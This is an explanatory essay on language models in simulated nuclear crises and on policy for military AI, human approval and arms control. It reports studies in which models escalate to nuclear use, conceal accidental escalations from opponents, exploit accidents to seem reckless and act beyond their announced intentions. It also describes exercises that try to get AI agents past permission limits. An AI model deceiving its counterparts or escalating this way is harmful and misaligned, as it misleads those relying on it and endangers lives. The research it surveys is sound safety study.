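SIPRI's paper suggests requiring several people to approve any step towards nuclear use. In the United States, Russia and France, one leader can order a launch alone, so a second approval could catch a mistake. But getting that approval would take time, and there may not be enough if only 3 minutes are left.

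A government can gain far more time by not launching on warning. France, for example, has no launch-on-warning policy. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait to see whether warheads land and still retaliate. It might lose its land-based missiles, and someone with the authority to order retaliation would have to survive. But the country would know within half an hour if the alarm was false.

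## What language models do in simulated crises

A leader who waits out a nuclear warning still has to decide what to do next, and some of the advice may come from a language model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even under human control, a model could influence which options a leader sees. Researchers can't study this influence in a real nuclear crisis, so they put models in simulated ones and record the models' choices.

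### How such an experiment works

The researcher writes a scenario and gives the model a role, such as a country's leader or an adviser, and a list of possible actions. In some experiments the model chooses once. In others, a program works out the consequences and the model chooses again. Because models can answer the same prompt differently each time, the researcher repeats the run before scoring the choices.

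Much of this work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, copies of one model played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each country chose up to three of 27 actions per turn, and a separate model described the results, according to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. All five models in the study escalated, sometimes suddenly.

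Their scoring gave −2 points for an action such as opening peace talks and 60 for a nuclear attack. A country that opened peace talks 30 times and launched one nuclear attack would have a total of zero, so an average score needs to be reported with a separate count of the worst actions. The menu of actions also affects the results, because a model that would have asked for more information has to do something else if the menu doesn't include that option.

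### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. On each turn, both models assessed their opponent, forecast its next action and announced an intention, which they were free to ignore. Then they acted at the same time.

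In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of battlefield nuclear use. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

The rules explain some of this. Whoever chose the higher action gained territory, a large enough lead won the game, and the number of deaths did not affect who won. The count of 20 games may also be slightly too high, because Payne's ladder ranks a threat to destroy cities above a battlefield nuclear strike. A model that had only made threats could therefore count as having passed the level of a battlefield strike.

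### How the models judged their opponents

Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's action 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2 and 51 percent for Gemini. A 50-point margin is wide at the bottom of the ladder, where a forecast of diplomatic protests would count as accurate even if the opponent sent troops across the border. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how far its opponent would escalate, and 11 percent of its forecasts were at least 200 points too low.

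The worst mistakes came near deadlines. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, so Gemini concluded that it was bluffing and forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes. If a country that plans to strike at the last moment holds back until then just as reliably as one that will never strike, restraint before the deadline has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of what the country will do on the last turn.

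In one scenario, Payne gave both sides the kind of warning that real leaders might face: intelligence showed the other side preparing a nuclear strike, and whoever struck first would probably survive. In one game, Claude pointed out that its briefing rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable, and began by pulling its forces back. In another, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. By then its opponent had issued several final warnings and was already using nuclear weapons, so Gemini was acting on more than the original report.

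### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. Its median peak on the escalation ladder rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening cities and a final warning). Claude's average action hardly changed.

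A deadline can make escalation more attractive even to a careful player. In a game with no fixed end, waiting may bring new information or a better position. But if the side with more territory after the last turn takes everything, a player who is behind on that turn will lose by waiting. In the terms used earlier, the deadline raises M, the loss from holding back, while the game gives the player little reason to care about F, the harm done by acting.

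But Payne's deadline scenarios also had different stories, so the deadline may not have caused the whole change. In one, the model read that its government faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". In another, the instructions called for decisive nuclear action. The best evidence that the deadline itself had an effect is a contest over mineral deposits, which had a 15-turn limit and no such encouragement. GPT-5.2 still escalated to nuclear use in both of its games there. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the program did not enforce the deadline and GPT-5.2 de-escalated.

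### What happened after accidents

Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. These simulated accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The program told only the model whose action it had replaced.

No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne's prompts invited models to consider doing so. Some tried to exploit accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless. Opponents treated accidental escalations as deliberate, which Payne compares to the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances.

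Opponents often had good reason, though, to assume that an escalation was intentional. Claude went beyond its announced intention in 70 percent of its mid-level actions. If about 10 of every 100 such actions were accidents, only about one in seven of the actions that went beyond its announcements was unintended. GPT-5.2 went well beyond its announcements only 10 percent of the time, so an opponent had much more reason to suspect an accident. Admitting an accident might not have helped much, since a model that had escalated on purpose could make the same excuse.

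Accidents also caused two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen several battlefield strikes in one game and a final warning in the other, and the program raised both to attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only escalate a model's action and that Payne included them in the totals for each model's behaviour. That is a good reason to distrust the totals, but it doesn't affect the finding that models did not disclose their accidents.

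The final warning is one step below all-out war, so any accident at that level starts a war. At a 15 percent risk per turn, a model that issued final warnings for five turns would have a 56 percent chance of accidentally starting a nuclear war.

### 380,000 answers

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, about half of them on escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a real country and chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and gave the models each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, with the options in random order.

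Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were more common. The share of answers in which a model chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

These figures can be consistent with Payne's because he counted games, whereas Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 9 percent chance of crossing the nuclear line, about 95 percent of games would include at least one choice that did. With a 2 percent chance, about 47 percent would. A model that rarely recommends a nuclear strike could still recommend one at some point in a long crisis.

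The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent some runs chose a nuclear option while others did not. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who wants that answer and asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting it at least once.

Changing the country that the models advised had a larger effect than changing the wording. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. A weaker state may rely more on nuclear threats, so this difference is not necessarily a bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

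### How much the set-up matters

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested a single move in a board game and got very different results. The model advises a nuclear-armed country whose opponent has no nuclear weapons. Touchent tells the model that the country's leaders expect to win and that a launch would win immediately, without retaliation, but does not mention civilians. All three studies included GPT-5.2.

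| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, one question about a crisis | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, games without a deadline | Reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Reached that level in every game |
| Touchent, board game with no possible retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of answers |

Any one of these rows alone would give a badly mistaken idea of how GPT-5.2 behaves. Even closely related models can differ. When neither side was ahead in Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English runs and Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none.

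Language also affected some models' decisions, though it should have no bearing on whether to destroy a country. When its side was already winning easily, Sonnet launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Touchent then added an instruction to the English prompt about which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance.

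Other studies disagree about how much wording matters. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, simulated the dispute over Greenland and found that all eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised possible American coercion. Emphasising international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back near its original level. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, found that models also gave inconsistent advice when they wrote their own recommendations instead of choosing from a menu. By contrast, Rivera and colleagues tried eight variations of their prompt and found few significant differences, but they ran each version only ten times and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

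### Making models less escalatory

If small changes can make a model more aggressive, they might also make it calmer. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested this in a version of Rivera and colleagues' game, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
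| Short summary of research on escalation | | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lowest temperature | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature here controls how random a model's choices are. It works like the correction for overconfident classifiers described earlier, but applies to the probability of each next piece of text. If a model had a 60 percent chance of choosing to negotiate, a temperature of 0.5 would raise that to 69 percent, and a temperature near zero would make it almost certain. The same would happen if the 60 percent choice were to attack. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a model more predictable, but makes it less likely to attack only if its most likely choice is a peaceful one.

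Instructing the model to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times across the ten original runs. This is encouraging, but the test used one model and a scenario that began without a conflict. It also measured only escalation, so a model that surrendered to every invader would score very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether countries achieved their goals, but conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Supporting that conclusion would require a test that also penalises missed attacks.

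### Comparison with human players

People also escalate in wargames, so a model's record means little without a human comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models in the same simulated crisis near Taiwan. In the scenario, an American AI weapon misfires and kills Chinese militia members, and the players have to decide how to respond, without the option of using nuclear weapons.

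GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9 actions, respectively. The models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets.

The researchers told the models that the president wanted to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with these priorities than without them, which should worry anyone who plans to control a model with written orders. The models also simulated groups of people poorly. Describing the players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, and the simulated discussions contained hardly any real disagreement.

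Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six newer models with students in four training exercises. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Random guessing would have matched the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time, since each choice had three to six options. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. The researchers did not report how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, so some of the disagreement may reflect how open the questions were.

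### The dispute over what this shows

Payne worries about language models that help select targets or assess an opponent, because a model that seems restrained in testing may behave differently in a crisis. He doesn't expect anyone to let one launch nuclear weapons. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he calls the models "sanguine" about crossing the nuclear threshold. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz also treat such simulations as evidence of danger in military systems.

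Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, reply that these games produce data about language models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They think models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Published nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter adversaries, and there is much less writing on how to accept defeat. This explanation is plausible, but an officer who takes advice from a model trained on such text could still be advised to escalate.

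In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that abstract scenarios reveal little about real escalation but that models can help strategists explore it. He gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then runs hundreds of simulations of conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. In the simulations, nuclear weapons tend to appear when a country is about to lose a conventional war, not when its survival is at stake. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with people and sees this as corroboration. The corroboration is weaker than it seems, because a model given lessons from wargames may repeat them.

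The objection that these experiments reveal more about the prompt than about the model is largely right, but it supports Payne's warning. Someone in a real headquarters also has to write the prompt, probably in a hurry, and may well mention a deadline or the need to win. It matters whether the model's advice depends on the things it should.

An experiment could test this by giving the same crisis to models and to experienced officers while varying one thing at a time. For example, raising the chance of an attack from 10 to 95 percent should change the recommendations, but changing the language of the analysis should not. Other versions would separate the deadline from the story and remove the reward for escalating. If the threshold for shooting is a 75 percent chance of an attack, a good adviser would almost never recommend it when the chance is 10 percent and would nearly always recommend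 it at 95 percent. Reliably distinguishing a 10 percent rate of bad recommendations from a 20 percent rate takes about 200 runs of each version, and several of these studies used only ten.

Payne's warning would be much stronger if models still recommended force more readily than the officers after the reward for escalation was removed. If the difference disappeared, the game's rules probably caused it. Keay's approach needs another test, comparing the paths a model describes with what new teams of people do in a crisis that the model's reading material doesn't cover.

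None of this would show whether bad advice changes decisions. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign officers to work with or without a model, sometimes give them plainly wrong advice, and count how often they follow it.

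## Setting limits on automated response

A defence ministry can't wait for such experiments, because it already has to decide which responses its machines may carry out alone. It also has to decide how much time and information people get to decide on the other responses, who can stop the machines, and how to test them before a crisis.

Military writers describe human control by the person's place in the "loop" from sensor to weapon. With a person in the loop, the machine waits for approval. With a person on the loop, it acts unless somebody stops it. With the person out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. These labels can be misleading, because an officer with only three seconds to use a veto is in practice out of the loop.

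In its doctrine, the American military expects to move from approving AI actions towards supervising them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing the change. In them, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

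### What a machine may do alone

Automation is easiest to justify for blocking hostile network traffic and isolating infected computers, because engineers can quickly undo both. The main danger is that an attacker may provoke a block, for instance by making hostile traffic appear to come from an ally's headquarters so that the defender cuts the ally off. A ministry can limit the damage by making each block lapse after an hour unless someone renews it, and by requiring a person's approval to disconnect anything that controls electricity or weapons.

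Automatic retaliation against the apparent source of an intrusion can hit a third party. In 2014 Edward Snowden told *Wired* that the NSA was developing a program called MonsterMind, which would block attacks and could also retaliate automatically. During Solar Sunrise, such a program might have attacked an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates.

In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used its last-resort gun system against a Houthi missile about a mile away. A missile flying at the speed of an airliner covers that distance in about six seconds, which leaves no time for discussion. The useful human decision comes earlier, when an officer turns on the automatic mode and sets its limits. The officer might set it to fire only at objects that are moving above a certain speed, heading for the ship, and inside a zone that friendly aircraft have orders to avoid.

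Reprisals need a person's approval because they do serious harm if the alarm is false, and waiting an hour for better evidence rarely makes them less effective.

### When approval is worth the delay

The usual argument against requiring human approval is that humans decide too slowly to win an engagement. Critics usually reply that approval given under extreme time pressure is only nominal, so it doesn't give humans control. A calculation shows how the two arguments are compatible.

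Take the earlier losses of 30 for shooting down a private plane and 10 for letting a drone through, and suppose there is a 90 percent chance that an approaching object is a drone. A machine that shoots at once has an expected loss of 0.1 × 30 = 3. Now add an officer who catches 80 percent of false alarms and never rejects a real attack, but whose delay lets a share q of real attackers through. The expected loss becomes:

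0.9 × q × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 30 = 9q + 0.6

This is below 3 as long as q is below about 27 percent, so the officer is worth having even if the delay lets one in four attackers through. But if he catches only 10 percent of false alarms because he lacks time or information, q must be below about 3 percent for him to be worth having. With nominal approval, the ministry therefore still faces most of the delay but gets little protection against false alarms.

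The calculation also supports automatic missile defence. When the chance of a real attack is 99 percent, even the careful officer is worth having only if the delay lets through fewer than about 2.4 percent of attackers.

### What the person needs

The official American, British and NATO wording does not specify how many minutes an officer should take or what to look at. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, compares it with Britain's "meaningful human control" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

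A ministry can find the minimum review time by giving officers realistic cases, some containing errors, and shortening the time allowed until they start to miss the errors. If officers need four minutes per case, three of them can handle 45 cases an hour. If the software produces 60 an hour, they will probably approve the other 15 unread unless the ministry adds an officer, slows the software or decides in advance what happens to the extra cases.

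The officer needs the estimated probability, the main competing explanation, the date of each record and access to the original evidence. It also helps to know what would be lost by waiting. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could do some of the checking by comparing a target with public websites such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab.

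### Who can stop it

The supervisor of an automatic system should be able to stop it without asking permission. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order on military and intelligence AI, defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A stop button alone doesn't meet that definition, because the supervisor also has to notice that something is wrong. The button also may not stop everything the system has started. If an AI agent has already given a drone its orders, the drone will keep flying after the agent is switched off.

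The ministry also has to choose what the system does when it loses contact. If it holds fire, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the link, but if it keeps operating, a broken radio could leave an armed machine that nobody can recall. It seems reasonable to let interceptors keep shooting at missiles inside a fixed zone for a limited time, while attack drones turn back.

Whether the supplier should be able to shut the system down is more contentious. The June order requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The order followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves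 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's actions against the company unprecedented and coercive.

The government has a good argument, since no commander wants a supplier to be able to switch off air defences during a raid. But the supplier may be the first to learn of a dangerous fault, perhaps from another customer, so it should at least have a direct line to the officer who can stop the system.

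### Testing the whole chain

The false report about the Chinese ship resulted from how a chatbot's answer passed from one person to the next, so testing each part separately would not have prevented it. Testers need to run the whole chain, from the first signal to the order.

A ministry can test how well its staff spot false reports by planting some among real ones. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds pictures of guns and bombs to X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screeners whether they caught them. Suppose a ministry plants 50 false reports among 1,000 genuine ones, and its staff reject 45 of the false ones. Their detection rate is 90 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent. The testers should also count how many genuine reports the staff rejected, because people who reject everything would catch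 every fake.

False reports planted in an exercise are dangerous if they reach live systems, as test data did at NORAD in 1979. Eurasia Review recommends giving AI agents in exercises only permissions that expire and that can't authorise real operations. Exercise directors would try to get past these restrictions by replaying an old briefing, inserting contradictory reports or sending a simulated order towards a protected live system. They would record what the system blocked, what reached a person, whether later tasks continued after the first agent stopped, and how long people took to regain control. The restrictions apply only to effects outside the exercise, so directors can still make the fictional enemy as cunning as they like, though some officers may object that the restrictions make exercises slow and artificial.

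A second method is to feed the system wrong sensor data. Testers can alter recordings of real flights by removing a friendly aircraft's transponder signal, shifting its position or sending the same false track to two sensors. The estimated probability of an attack should not jump because one error appears twice. Before 2003, a test with a descending friendly jet whose transponder was not working might have shown that the Patriot tended to classify such jets as missiles.

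Showing that an error is rare takes a huge number of trials. For friendly aircraft to make up only 1 percent of the Patriot's engagements in the 2003 Iraq war, the system would have needed an error rate of about 1 in 450,000 friendly flights. By the rule of three used earlier, confirming that rate would take about 1.35 million friendly flights without a mistake, equal to the number in 33 such wars. Only simulation can supply that many flights, but a simulation includes only the faults its designers thought of.

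The third method is to have the system record, for each assessment, the stated probability, the evidence available at the time, what the person decided, how long the decision took and, later, the outcome. It takes roughly 85 cases with known outcomes to tell whether events given a 90 percent probability happen 90 percent of the time or 80. Telling a 1 percent rate from a 2 percent rate takes about 1,000 cases, so no ministry will be able to check its estimates of very rare attacks this way.

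In the GAO's October 2026 survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, officials on six had identified risks in operational use, and officials on four said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ. The GAO's Alissa Czyz said these principles are in a memo, not a binding instruction. The June order gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods, some of which may stay classified.

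There is also pressure to test less before deployment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo by Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, on counter-drone systems. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and approvers to issue interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Delay is a real risk, as the soldiers at Tower 22 found after the Army refused them a better radar. But the memo also tells approvers to reuse other services' test results, and a detector that works in a desert may raise far more false alarms on a coast with many gulls. The memo doesn't change the rules on when crews may use these systems.

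An outsider, such as a member of a parliamentary defence committee, could judge whether a system is ready by asking:

1. Which responses may it carry out alone, and what limits apply to place, time and number?
2. How many planted errors do the people who approve its other responses catch, at the pace they will face in a war?
3. Can they open the original evidence and see how old it is?
4. Who can stop the system, and how long did stopping everything take in the last test?
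5. What does it do when it loses contact or can't identify an object?
6. How many false alarms a day does it raise at a site like the one it will protect?
7. When it has stated a probability of 90 percent, how often has it been right?
8. Who will monitor it after deployment, and what error rate would take it out of service?

A ministry may have good reason to keep some answers secret. If it doesn't know them, the system isn't ready.

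### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to make failures less likely and less serious. Developers must show that a weapon works reliably under realistic conditions, and senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Human-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks on bases and ships are exempt from that review. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

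Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon can waive the senior reviews and that key terms remain ambiguous. Congress has since addressed waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA), which concerns notifying lawmakers when the Pentagon grants one.

The directive also has gaps. It lacks specific testing protocols for AI, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes. It doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors to weapons should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. The directive exempts cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiment described earlier, was a Pentagon official at the time and told reporters that other policies already governed them (DefenseScoop, 2023).

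The June order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and requires yearly reviews after that. In a letter that month, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked how the update would prevent friendly fire. He warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily introduced systems to cause incidents that would make American forces lose their bases abroad. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December.

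The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for faster adoption of AI to create an "AI-first" force. It requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, so the laws of war still apply, but suppliers cannot impose stricter limits of their own.

### Nuclear decisions

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 includes a statement of policy from Congress that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers how people execute the order, but not the advice that leads to it.

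The Biden administration's 2024 guidance on AI forbade agencies from using AI to remove a person from actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision on nuclear use. The June 2026 order rescinded that guidance. The new order's public text has no rule on nuclear use, though it also called for a classified annex.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI cites China's account of the meeting, and notes that France, Britain and the United States made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement is a political promise with no inspections. It also doesn't define control, so a president who had three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would arguably be complying with it.

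### The talks in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead.

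A group of government experts will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity, because 163 states had backed a call for negotiations the month before.

The experts already have a draft, and the Netherlands has led work on it since 2024. The number of states that accept it as a basis for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The 2025 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. Software that recommends a target to a person would therefore fall outside this definition.

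| Rule | Whom it binds now | Decision-support software | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Outside, unless it is part of a weapon | Exempt |
| January 2026 AI strategy | The Pentagon, and suppliers through contracts | Encourages use | No separate public limit |
| 2025 nuclear policy statement | US government, as policy | May advise the president | Does not regulate hacking of nuclear command |
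| Lima statement | No one legally | May advise either leader | Not covered |
| Geneva mandate | No one yet | Outside the 2025 draft's definition | Probably outside |

None of these rules would clearly have applied to the false report about the Chinese ship or to an automated reply to a cyberattack. Erskine and Miller point out that debate about military AI has focused on how states fight wars and neglected how they decide to start them.

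### Hotlines, notices and pauses

When one government's machine does something unintended, the other government has to decide whether to believe it was an accident. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. India acknowledged the accident two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. In August it dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed procedure.

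Pakistan did not retaliate, but in a war it might not have waited two days, and the changed explanation might have looked like a lie. A better first notice would come within minutes and include only what the sender knows, such as that the missile was theirs, nobody ordered the launch and no more are coming. The sender can explain the cause later, and with AI it may have to, because, as Fujimoto and Benz warn, a government may be unable to explain why its system failed or guarantee that it won't fail again.

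A denial alone is weak evidence. Like the claim of an escaped test described earlier, it might only double the odds that the incident was an accident, raising the probability from 50 to 67 percent. Suppose the government also hands over flight records and grounds the rest of its drones. If 60 percent of innocent governments that deny intent would do this, but only 5 percent of guilty ones would, the likelihood ratio is 12, and the probability of an accident rises from 67 to 96 percent.

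Such notices have precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any unexplained nuclear incident, and about unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Governments could agree to give the same notice when an autonomous weapon fires without orders.

A launch notice can prevent a false alarm only if it reaches the radar crews. In January 1995, Russian crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached them. Crisis calls also require both governments to take part. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined an American request for a call between defence ministers.

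A hotline call may do little to establish who was responsible for a cyber operation. The United States and Russia agreed on a hotline for cyber incidents in 2013, and the Obama administration reportedly used a related channel in 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the election. Russia continued to deny interfering.

A hotline is also too slow for an exchange between machines that lasts seconds. The two sides could agree that after an unexplained clash, neither will retaliate for an hour, though each may still shoot down anything that attacks it. An aggressor could use that hour to prepare another attack, so the pause should be short and end if another attack comes. A government can get part of the benefit without an agreement by programming its own systems to stop firing after a set number of shots until an officer renews their permission. This limit would be risky against a large swarm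 unless an officer is ready to renew permission quickly.

### Why verification is hard

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used neutron readings to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. But a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be physically identical, and a software update could turn one into the other after the inspectors leave.

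Inspecting the software wouldn't be enough to verify limits on automated response, because researchers can't yet reliably predict what a model will do in a crisis by examining its inner workings. Inspection would also show a rival how to fool the system. Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that armed forces use for AI, but acknowledge that nobody has established how closely computing power corresponds to the danger. They compare the problem to that of biological weapons, where decades of talks have failed to produce formal verification, partly because the same research has civilian uses.

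Agreements about visible behaviour are easier to check. Radar can show whether armed drones stay 20 miles from a border, but not who or what is flying them. Rival governments could also make their records harder to forge after an accident. Each day, they could exchange digital fingerprints of their drones' logs, which reveal nothing about the logs' contents. If one government later had to hand over a log, the other could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it since. The log could still have been false from the start, and it would not show orders given by phone.
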